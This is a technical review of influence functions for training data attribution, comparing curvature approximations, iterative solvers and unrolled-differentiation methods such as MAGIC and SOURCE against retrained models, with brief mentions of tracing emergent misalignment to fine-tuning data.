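Retraining is the surest way to test which curvature matrix ranks training examples better, but a reliable answer takes thousands of training runs, and a full comparison also needs the exact Hessian. Both are feasible only for very small networks. The first experiments on such networks led to a dispute over whether influence functions work in neural networks at all. Later experiments, with more careful retraining, found that more accurate curvature approximations usually give better attributions.

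### An early dispute about fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) left out one training example at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in loss. The smallest network classified the Iris dataset (four measurements for each of 150 flowers), and its influence estimates could use the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network was widened from 8 to 50 units.

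On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a small convolutional network but only 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Weight decay did not always help. On small color photographs, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

Curvature approximations explained little of this. On Iris, replacing the exact inverse with an iterative estimate lowered the correlation only slightly, though it lowered it more in deeper networks. Noise in the measured effects was probably a bigger problem for large networks. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, training for two more epochs (passes over the data) with nothing removed changed one test image's loss by 0.68. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be larger than the effect of removing a single photograph.

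Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They also questioned the retraining procedure. The influence formula assumes that the model stays close to the minimum it started from, but on handwritten digits the test loss fluctuated as training resumed, which suggests that the model had left that minimum.

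Epifano and colleagues also object that a rank correlation can be as high as 0.85 when the predicted effect sizes are badly wrong. This matters less to an investigator who only needs the order. They also found poor correlations for larger networks and couldn't determine why. Their reply weakened the evidence for fragility, but it did not show that the estimates were accurate.

### Five matrices scored against the same retrained models

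Hong and colleagues avoided much of the noise by removing half of the training images at a time and averaging over 50 random seeds. Their networks had about 1,200 to 9,600 parameters, few enough to compute and invert the exact Hessian. They used tanh, a smooth activation function, so that the residual (the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops) would not vanish within layers as it does with ReLU.

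They scored the training images with five matrices, each of which adds one approximation to the one before:

1. The exact Hessian.
2. The Gauss-Newton matrix, which drops the residual.
3. The block Gauss-Newton matrix, which also drops the links between layers.
4. EK-FAC, which also restricts each layer's eigenvectors to Kronecker products.
5. K-FAC, which also restricts the eigenvalues to products.

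To measure how far a matrix $\hat H$ is from the Hessian $H$, they computed

$$\frac{\|H\hat H^{-1}v - v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

and averaged it over the training gradients $v$. The result is zero if $\hat H^{-1}$ exactly undoes $H$. They could not compare the inverses directly because $H$ often has none. Even the exact Hessian can have some error by this measure, because they discarded its smallest eigenvalues instead of using damping.

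Down the list of matrices, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) generally fell while the matrix error rose. The gaps between matrices narrowed as training approached convergence. Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every matrix, including the exact Hessian, so depth seems to make attribution harder, as Basu and colleagues argued. Width had a smaller effect.

The tables below divide the total decline from the Hessian to K-FAC into four steps. The first number in each cell is the step's share of the added matrix error, and the second is its share of the lost LDS, both in percent. Each column adds up to 100, so the LDS figures are shares of a total that varies between settings, although Hong and colleagues call them percentage points in their text.

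Training length, for networks with 8 layers of 16 units:

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 / 71.6 | 2.6 / 19.4 | 0.04 / 5.2 |
| Gauss-Newton to block Gauss-Newton | 6.7 / 13.1 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 8.3 / 47.0 |
| Block Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC | 29.6 / −2.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 50.7 / 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 / 17.6 | 58.1 / 24.0 | 41.0 / 39.2 |

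Depth, for networks with 16 units per layer after 100 epochs:

| Step | 1 layer | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 0.1 / 11.7 | 0.2 / 39.7 | 2.6 / 19.4 |
| Gauss-Newton to block Gauss-Newton | 6.6 / 8.8 | 9.2 / 25.0 | 12.6 / 26.3 |
| Block Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC | 28.5 / 33.8 | 38.6 / 11.7 | 26.8 / 30.4 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 64.8 / 45.6 | 52.0 / 23.6 | 58.1 / 24.0 |

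Width, for networks with one hidden layer after 100 epochs:

| Step | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 1.3 / 11.8 | 3.8 / 18.6 | 9.2 / 14.5 |
| Gauss-Newton to block Gauss-Newton | 19.9 / 47.3 | 21.6 / 25.4 | 19.9 / 42.8 |
| Block Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC | 9.1 / 10.0 | 39.2 / 20.8 | 26.2 / 10.5 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 69.7 / 30.9 | 35.4 / 35.2 | 44.8 / 32.2 |

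K-FAC's eigenvalues are the largest source of matrix error in six of the eight distinct settings. Hong and colleagues' tables don't support the claim in their abstract that the eigenvalues also account for most of the loss in attribution quality. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for at most 46% of the lost LDS in any setting, and 31% on average. Dropping the links between layers accounts for almost as much of the loss, 29% on average, although it adds only 13% of the matrix error.

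This matters when choosing a method because EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues but still leaves out interactions between layers. Hong and colleagues found that the share of the Gauss-Newton matrix outside the layer blocks rose strongly with network depth and fell only slightly during training. EK-FAC's eigenvectors also matched the true ones less well in deeper networks.

### Why a small matrix error can cost so much

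Replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton adds 3.5% of the matrix error at 10 epochs but, surprisingly, accounts for 72% of the lost LDS. For the network with four layers, it adds 0.2% of the matrix error and accounts for 40% of the lost LDS.

The error measure itself explains part of this. Suppose $\hat H$ has the same eigenvectors as $H$ but eigenvalues $\hat\mu_i$ instead of $\mu_i$. For a training gradient with components $g_i$, the vector $H\hat H^{-1}g - g$ has components

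$$e_i = \left(\frac{\mu_i}{\hat\mu_i}-1\right)g_i.$$

The error in the influence score for a query with components $q_i$ is

$$\sum_i q_i g_i\left(\frac{1}{\hat\mu_i}-\frac{1}{\mu_i}\right)=\sum_i \frac{q_i}{\mu_i}\,e_i.$$

Unlike the matrix measure, the score therefore divides each error by the true curvature. An error in a direction with very low curvature can dominate the score while barely changing the matrix measure.

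Suppose the true curvature is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one, and the query gradient is (1, 1). There are four kinds of training gradient. One approximation doubles the steep curvature, and another multiplies the flat curvature by 20.

| Training gradient | True score | Score with steep curvature doubled | Score with flat curvature 20 times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 11 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
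| (−1, 0.1) | 9 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, −0.1) | −9 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −0.1) | −11 | −10.5 | −1.5 |
| **Matrix error** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| **Correlation with true scores** | 1 | 0.999 | 0.53 |

Doubling the steep curvature produces 28 times as much matrix error as the change in the flat direction, but it leaves the ranking of training examples unchanged. The flat-direction error swaps the two middle examples and reverses the signs of their influence scores.

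Dropping the residual may cause the same kind of error. Early in training, the residual can make the curvature negative in some directions, but Gauss-Newton curvature is never negative. If the true curvature in the example's flat direction were −0.01 and the approximation gave +0.01, the matrix error would be only 0.04, but that direction's contribution would have the wrong sign.

The exact Hessian's strong performance at 10 epochs is still odd, since the influence formula assumes a minimum that the network hasn't reached. The lack of damping may have exaggerated its advantage. Inverting a Gauss-Newton eigenvalue just above the cutoff of 0.0001 multiplies its direction's contribution by almost 10,000. In the exact Hessian, the residual may move the same eigenvalue further from zero, which would make the multiplier smaller. Damping would limit the multiplier for both matrices, so the gap between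 them could be much smaller in ordinary use. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither damping nor other cutoffs.

They also report considerable uncertainty for networks that are deep or trained briefly, and the 72% comes from a network that is both. Some of the shares vary with network width in ways that are hard to explain. With one hidden layer and 100 epochs, the loss from dropping the links between layers is 9% of the total at 16 units, 47% at 32, 25% at 64 and 43% at 128.

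Retraining strengthens the study because all five matrices are tested against the same retrained models, and averaging removes much of the noise that affected the earlier dispute. But the networks are tiny, and the study includes no convolutional networks or transformers. The 10-epoch result is especially hard to apply to language models because their residuals may largely cancel, even though their training also stops before a minimum.

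### Iterative solvers and how they fail

An investigator can avoid K-FAC's assumptions by solving for the inverse-curvature product step by step. Koh and Liang used LiSSA, a solver that repeats

$$x \leftarrow x-\alpha\left[(G+\lambda I)x-\nabla f\right],$$

where $\nabla f$ is the query gradient, $G$ the curvature matrix, $\lambda$ the damping and $\alpha$ a step size. Each step estimates $G$ from a new random batch of training data, and the solver can average several runs to reduce the noise.

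The error shrinks most slowly in the flat directions. Without damping, each step multiplies the remaining error in direction $i$ by $1-\alpha\mu_i$, and $\alpha$ can't be much larger than one over the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the error in the flat direction shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so reducing it to 1% of its starting value takes about 4,600 steps.

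Conjugate gradient usually needs fewer steps because it chooses each step's direction and length so that later steps don't undo earlier ones. It needs only a routine that multiplies the curvature matrix by a vector, as *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) explains. But every multiplication must use the same matrix, so noise from small random batches can disrupt it. It is also designed for positive curvature. In experiments with a model that handles images and text, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports that conjugate gradient on the raw Hessian repeatedly met negative curvature and stopped early. The largest influence score also depended on whether the limit was 10, 40 or 160 steps.

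The same paper shows that a stable solution may contain little curvature information. A damped empirical Fisher was easy to invert, but the resulting vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the query gradient, so the scores approached plain gradient similarity.

Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2024), in *HyperINF*, use Schulz's method, which improves an estimate $X$ of the whole inverse matrix:

$$X \leftarrow X\left(2I-(G+\lambda I)X\right).$$

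Each step squares the remaining error matrix, so in the example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.01, starting from $X=0.1I$, the method needs 13 steps instead of 4,600. But every step multiplies entire matrices, so the matrix has to be small. Zhou and colleagues keep it small for models fine-tuned with LoRA by assuming that the columns of an adapter's gradient are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. Under this assumption, the matrix is a Kronecker product in which one factor is the identity. The method inverts this matrix accurately, but it is a fairly crude approximation of the curvature.

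In the paper's test with random matrices, HyperINF reached a low error, while LiSSA and DataInf were often far from the correct answer. The comparison may be unfair to LiSSA, because the version the paper describes always uses a step size of 1 and so diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2. Ignoring damping, the largest eigenvalue of this kind of random matrix stays below 2 only when there are at least about six times as many samples as dimensions. A smaller step size would prevent the divergence but make the solver slower.

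### Combining EK-FAC with a solver

ASTRA uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, which rescales LiSSA's steps so that all directions converge at similar speeds. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the eigenvalues 10 and 0.01 as 8 and 0.02. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 and no damping, each step reduces the error by 62.5% in the steep direction and 25% in the flat one, so about 16 steps are enough. Inaccuracies in EK-FAC's estimates affect only the speed of convergence, not the final answer. Unlike conjugate gradient, ASTRA works despite the noise from small random batches.

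Wang and colleagues, who developed ASTRA, compared it with EK-FAC at the same damping on two regression datasets, three image tasks with fully connected networks, one with a convolutional network, and a small language model. For the ground truth, they trained 10,000 models for each regression dataset and 5,000 for each image task. Their networks for digits and clothing had about 570,000 parameters, far more than those of Hong and colleagues.

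ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. It reached around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging the scores of several independently trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, the convolutional network, where the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA after averaging. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different image positions are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same at every position. ASTRA does not depend on either assumption. Some of the difference could also come from the averaging.

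On images of clothing, ASTRA's advantage was much clearer after averaging over several models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the influence formula's assumptions, such as that the loss has a unique minimum, were sometimes the main limit for a single model, and that better curvature approximations help more once averaging reduces that problem.

Applying ASTRA to SOURCE also improved the LDS in most settings. SOURCE divides the training run into segments and follows an example's effect through them, instead of assuming that training reached a minimum.

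These results, obtained with damping and in larger networks, support the conclusion that more accurate curvature improves attribution. But they don't separate the effects of restoring the links between layers and correcting the eigenvectors. ASTRA also uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it can't recover anything lost by dropping the residual term from the Hessian.

Wang and colleagues tracked the solvers' progress on four tasks. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA progressed slowly. LiSSA's best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 depending on the task, and its LDS was very sensitive to this choice. A step size of 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all four tasks.

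This helps explain why influence functions computed with LiSSA performed poorly in several older public comparisons, sometimes worse than the plain dot product of gradients. In principle, LiSSA makes fewer assumptions than EK-FAC, so its poor results may mean only that the solver stopped too early or used a bad step size. A benchmark in which gradient similarity beats an influence function is weak evidence against using curvature unless the solver has converged.

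### Finding mislabeled examples

Researchers also often test influence functions by searching for wrong labels, because they can plant the errors themselves. The usual score is self-influence, $g^\top M^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the example's gradient and $M$ is the damped curvature matrix. An example with a wrong label tends to score highly because nothing else in the data leads the model to predict that label.

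In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ranked the original MNIST digits by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabeled or ambiguous. They also changed 10% of the labels at random in several image datasets and found that self-influence helped locate the changed ones. In a separate retraining test, their influence scores had an LDS between 0.43 and 0.50 on networks ranging from a small convolutional network to an image transformer. They did not compare how well different curvature matrices or solvers found the wrong labels.

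Their theoretical argument for preferring EK-FAC to LiSSA omits EK-FAC's main errors, the wrong eigenvectors and the missing links between layers, which experiments by Hong and colleagues show to be harmful. Their formula for EK-FAC's error assumes that its eigenvectors are the true ones and that only its eigenvalues can be wrong. But EK-FAC measures the eigenvalues along its eigenvectors, so if the eigenvectors were correct, the eigenvalues would be too, apart from sampling noise.

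Detecting wrong labels is also an easy test for curvature approximations. If a logistic regression gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, a mislabeled example has a gradient nine times as large as a correctly labeled one with an equally large input. Self-influence depends on the square of the gradient, so the curvature would have to differ by a factor of 81 to cancel this difference. Crude approximations may therefore be good enough for this task. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses only the diagonal of the Hessian for handwritten digits, and only the last layer's Hessian for chest X-rays.

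Ignoring curvature can work better than approximating it badly. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) tested how often different methods found the correct label for photographs that human annotators had mislabeled. On the noisiest set of labels, LiSSA was right 19% of the time and DataInf 21%. TracIn, which sums gradient dot products from several points during training without a curvature matrix, was right 51% of the time. The paper's own method, which looks for flat minima of the validation loss, was right 86% of the time.

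A method can succeed at this task and still be unable to trace a disposition. Self-influence doesn't involve a query, so it can't distinguish the sources of different behaviors. If a fine-tuning dataset is almost entirely bad advice, a typical harmful document resembles the rest of the data, so the model may fit it well and its self-influence may be low.

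## Retrained language models: how much of the error is due to curvature

Even a small language model has too many parameters for researchers to compute its exact Hessian, so they can't run the five-matrix comparison that Hong and colleagues ran on tiny networks. They can still retrain a small language model a few hundred times and compare complete attribution methods, but these methods differ in several ways besides the curvature matrix.

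### The Bergson comparison

To validate their library, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times to measure the effect of removing data. They used 50 held-out passages as queries. The table gives the average linear datamodeling score (LDS) of four methods, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
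| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, with approximate curvature at each | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | The final checkpoint, with uncompressed gradients | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | The final checkpoint, with compressed gradients and an empirical Fisher | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

The intervals don't overlap, so the order of the methods is unlikely to be due to chance. EK-FAC's Pearson correlation with the measured losses was 0.295, so its scores explain roughly 9% of the variance between retrained models, compared with about 96% for MAGIC's.

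### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the whole training run as a function that takes the weights of the training examples as inputs and outputs the query. Each training step is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the exact rate at which the query changes with each example's weight.

Take plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples. If something displaces the parameters slightly before step $k$, the step multiplies that displacement by $I-\eta H_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. An example with gradient $g_k$ that appears at step $k$ of a run with $T$ steps therefore contributes

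$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla f^\top (I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{k+1})\,g_k$$

to the derivative of the query $f$ with respect to its weight. An example that appears several times has one such term for each appearance.

MAGIC computes all these terms in a single backward pass. It starts with the query gradient at the end of training. At each earlier step, it records the contribution of every example in the batch, then multiplies the vector by that step's factor. When the optimizer is Adam, as is usual for language models, it also tracks Adam's running averages. The method needs only Hessian-vector products, so it never approximates, damps or inverts a curvature matrix.

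The backward pass needs the parameters from every step in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much memory. MAGIC saves the parameters from a few steps and recomputes the rest. Bergson adds a variant that saves on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ states for a run of $T$ steps, or about 100 when $T$ is 10,000. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

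The derivative is useful only if the trained model responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and in many standard training setups it doesn't. Adam divides by the square root of a running average that can be close to zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant under the root to keep the derivative from becoming extremely large.

MAGIC's scores also show how accurate a linear prediction can be. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from simple stories. MAGIC's LDS was 0.995 when they removed a random 1% of the passages and 0.996 for 5%. On a photograph classifier trained from scratch, it was 0.91 and 0.78 for the same percentages. Removing a little data from a short fine-tuning run thus has an almost perfectly linear effect. Influence functions also assume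 linearity, so that assumption probably accounts for little of EK-FAC's error in this kind of run.

### Following the run in segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, which approximates the same calculation with less compute. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the Hessian and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. It estimates both by averaging over saved checkpoints, using EK-FAC for the Hessian.

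With a constant Hessian, the long product becomes a geometric series. A segment of $K$ steps then multiplies the part of a training gradient along a direction of curvature $\mu$ by approximately

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\mu}}{\mu},$$

where the classical influence function has $1/\mu$. The table compares the two for 100 steps of size 0.1, along with a damped influence function whose damping is $1/(\eta K)=0.1$.

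| Curvature $\mu$ | Classical, $1/\mu$ | One segment of SOURCE | Damped, $1/(\mu+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

Along flat directions, training ends before the parameters move as far as the classical formula predicts. Damping approximates this limit, so a damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment. The comparison also suggests a way to set the damping value from the step size and length of training, instead of tuning it.

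When training has several segments, each later segment also multiplies the effect of an early example by $e^{-\eta K\mu}$. With the same numbers, one segment leaves 90% of an effect along a direction of curvature 0.01 but only 0.005% along a direction of curvature 1. Later training therefore erases an early document's effect, except along directions in which the loss on the later data is nearly flat. An influence function computed at the final checkpoint can't separate training stages in this way, which is a serious limitation for someone asking whether a disposition came from pretraining or from fine-tuning.

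Bae, Lin and colleagues' own experiments used six checkpoints in three segments and covered small regression, image and text tasks, including GPT-2 on WikiText. With a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC influence functions on all of these tasks. Its advantage was largest where the influence formula's assumptions fail most clearly. When they trained networks for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, SOURCE did best, and EK-FAC influence functions did worse than TracIn, which uses several checkpoints but no curvature matrix.

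### What the gaps isolate

In the Bergson table, SOURCE has an LDS 0.13 higher than EK-FAC. SOURCE was also designed to use EK-FAC matrices, so this gain comes mainly from using more of the training run rather than from approximating the curvature better at any one point.

TrackStar's LDS is 0.07 lower than EK-FAC's, which Quirke and colleagues consider consistent with TrackStar's compression to 1,024 numbers for each part of the network. But TrackStar also uses observed labels, as the empirical Fisher does, rescales gradients by the optimizer's statistics, and normalizes each gradient to length 1. Normalization alone could lower the LDS, because the LDS is based on sums of scores and normalization discards differences in the size of documents' effects. The comparison is therefore not evidence against the empirical Fisher.

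The largest gap, between MAGIC and every other method, is the hardest to interpret because MAGIC does more than replace the approximate curvature. It also drops the assumption that one checkpoint (or a handful) can represent the whole run, and it accounts for the optimizer and the order of the training data. Bergson's trainer can retrain with the same data order and batches, setting only the removed examples' losses to zero. MAGIC's near-perfect score suggests that the 400 retrained models shared their random choices in this way, which favors a method that differentiates through that exact run.

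Two more rows in the table would help isolate the effect of curvature. A row using the exact damped Gauss-Newton matrix at the final checkpoint, as ASTRA does, would show how much of EK-FAC's shortfall a better matrix would eliminate. A row using the identity matrix would show how much EK-FAC gains over gradient similarity.

Other experiments come closer to changing only the curvature. Wang and colleagues improved the LDS in most settings by replacing EK-FAC with ASTRA inside SOURCE, a swap that changes the curvature but not the checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested HYDRA on a clothing classifier. HYDRA follows the training run but sets every Hessian to zero, and they concluded that an accurate Hessian is important for good attribution. Curvature therefore contributes to the error, but how much it contributes in a language model is unknown.

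Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on instruction data with LoRA adapters and predicted its loss on exam questions after removing a random 1% of the data. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than random guessing. This result is more worrying for anyone tracing a disposition, because the setup is closer than the WikiText one to the fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment. However, the queries were individual exam questions, and a query that combines many misaligned replies might have a stronger signal.

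Combining replies also reduces the compute MAGIC needs. Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of query gradients, so an average over hundreds of misaligned replies needs only one pass. Accurate attributions for each separate query need many more passes. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their best method had an LDS of 0.39 on the language model, compared with 0.995 for one pass per query.

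MAGIC also requires control over the training run. If a developer has published only a model's final parameters, someone who fine-tunes the model can use MAGIC to trace the fine-tuning but not the pretraining. Single-checkpoint methods remain the main option for pretraining in that case, and their memory requirements limit the choice of matrix. On one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, Quirke and colleagues ran gradient dot products on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but EK-FAC only on models with up to 14 billion.

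### The question that damped Gauss-Newton answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues offered a different explanation for the poor match with retraining. They argued that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to another question. They divided the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap arises because retraining starts from scratch, while an influence function describes movement away from the trained parameters.
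2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the parameters near their current values.
3. The non-convergence gap exists because developers stop training early. Further training would change the model even if nobody removed any data.
4. The linearization error comes from extrapolating along a straight line.
5. The solver error is the inaccuracy of LiSSA or whichever solver computes the inverse-curvature product.

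They removed 20 random examples one at a time and measured how far each part moved the network's outputs on the training data. The first three parts dominated in every neural network they tested. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer transformer trained for ten epochs on the Penn Treebank, the non-convergence gap was the largest part.

Bae, Ng and colleagues regard the first three parts as differences between questions and only the last two as errors. They call the answer to the modified question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of $z_m$ from a model with trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is

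$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i D_i\big(u_i(\theta),u_i(\theta^s)\big)-\frac1n L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs $u_i$ on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on $z_m$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new outputs exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones:

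$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell_i(u)-\ell_i(u^s)-\nabla \ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs. For squared loss, this is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The observed labels cancel in both cases. The effect is to train the model on its own current predictions, which makes the current parameters optimal by construction, however early training stopped.

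The damped Gauss-Newton matrix is the natural choice because it is exactly the Hessian of the new objective. The divergence has zero slope at the current outputs, so the Hessian's residual term vanishes, leaving $G+\lambda I$. In the earlier two-weight network, with an output of 1 and a target of 0.5, the true Hessian had a negative eigenvalue. The PBRF in effect changes the target to 1, and the Hessian becomes $G$. *Steering by Influence* describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as an exact influence for this objective rather than an approximate influence for the original one. The empirical Fisher lacks this justification because it depends on the labels, which the divergence does not use.

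On digit classifiers, Bae, Ng and colleagues found the following rank correlations between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

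With only 20 removals per network, a correlation can easily be off by 0.2, but the difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be noise. The solver error is small, but it comes from LiSSA applied to the full Gauss-Newton matrix, so it doesn't include the errors of K-FAC or EK-FAC. The breakdown also doesn't isolate the error from dropping the residual, which is included in the non-convergence gap.

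*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor practical performance of the original influence function. The PBRF describes how a finished model would change if it had to fit one document slightly worse and otherwise keep its predictions. This makes the mathematics valid, but it doesn't answer the original question, which an investigator may still care about, of whether a model trained without that document would have acquired the disposition. A document that steered the model early in training could have a large effect on whether it acquired the disposition, even if the PBRF shows almost no effect on the finished model.

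The first tests of EK-FAC for attribution in language models also used the PBRF as the ground truth. In these 2023 tests on small models, Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC did better than gradient dot products and about as well as LiSSA, an iterative solver that takes far more computation. The tests showed that EK-FAC could replace an iterative solver, but they couldn't show whether the damped Gauss-Newton matrix is the right one for predicting the effect of retraining, because that matrix is correct for the PBRF by definition.

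### Why one retraining is a poor ground truth

Suppose that removing a document lowers the log-probability of an unwanted reply by 0.01, and that this log-probability varies between training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Retraining one model without the document then provides almost no information about the document's effect. An experimenter would need 800 models trained with the document and 800 without it to reduce the standard error to half the effect.

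Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, compared nine attribution methods and found that all were close to random at predicting leave-one-out retraining of neural networks, although six did better than random on the LDS. Bae, Lin and colleagues also found that every method, including SOURCE, did worse when they removed only one example. Since methods with and without curvature matrices fail together, the measurement probably explains at least part of the failure.

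Ilyas and Engstrom express the problem as a sum of two errors. If $\hat f$ is the prediction and $f$ the result of a random training run, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term, because the second comes from the randomness of training.

One response is to predict averages over many runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, extend this to predicting how the whole distribution of trained models depends on the data. They show that, in this framework, influence functions are a limit of differentiating through training, even if the loss isn't convex. On this view, influence functions don't describe any one model, so comparing them with one retrained model is a mistake. Bae, Lin and colleagues also averaged the scores themselves over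 ten models, which considerably improved the LDS of EK-FAC influence functions and SOURCE.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initialization and data order, which removes the second term. They call this single-model attribution. It can lower the scores of methods that predict the average effect across runs. If the average effect accounts for a quarter of the variance in how one particular run responds to removals, even a perfect prediction of the average would have a correlation of only 0.5 with that run's responses. EK-FAC's 0.257 may therefore understate how well it predicts averages. The reduction may be modest for fine-tuning, though, since Quirke and colleagues describe their scores as comparable to earlier ones, and the earlier SOURCE experiments averaged over seeds.

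Someone who wants to know why a particular deployed model is misaligned needs attribution for that model, while a developer cleaning a dataset before the next training run needs attribution averaged over training runs.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) avoids computing the inverse Hessian. The method samples many slightly different versions of the model near the trained parameters, favoring those with low training loss, and measures how the query varies together with the loss on each training example across these samples.

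To see why this works, let the probability of parameters $\theta$ be proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-nJ(\theta)-\tfrac{n\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $J$ is the average training loss. Removing example $z_m$ multiplies this by $\exp(L(z_m,\theta))$, and to first order the average of $f$ then changes by the covariance between $f$ and $L(z_m,\theta)$. If the loss is quadratic around $\theta^*$, the parameters have covariance $\frac1n(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which gives

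$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f,L(z_m,\cdot)\big)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

This is the damped influence function. A real network's loss isn't quadratic, and the sampled covariance reflects the actual shape of the loss, including the links between layers that K-FAC and EK-FAC discard. Kreer and colleagues report state-of-the-art results in predicting retraining outcomes and say that the method scales to models with billions of parameters.

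The method's drawback is sampling noise, which causes the most trouble at the top of a ranking. With 1,000 independent samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 0.03. Among a million unrelated documents, around 70 would have a correlation above 0.12 by chance, enough to fill a top-ten list. The method may therefore be better at predicting the effect of removing a group of documents than at identifying individual influential ones.

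### Removing many examples at once

An investigator who wants to eliminate a disposition will usually delete many documents at once. The standard estimate of the effect adds up the documents' individual scores, but each score is calculated using the curvature of the full dataset, which includes the deleted documents.

A Newton step corrects for this by using only the remaining examples' curvature:

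$$\Delta\theta=\Big(\sum_{i\notin T}\nabla^2L(z_i,\theta^*)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^*),$$

where $T$ is the group removed. It is much more accurate for simple models but needs a new inverse for every group, and it no longer gives each document its own score. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise that computes a Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In logistic regression, this simply divides the ordinary score by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, its own share of the curvature that holds the parameters in place. An example with a leverage of 0.5 has its score doubled, while one with a leverage of 0.01 gains only 1%. Rescaling can therefore change the ranking in favor of unusual examples.

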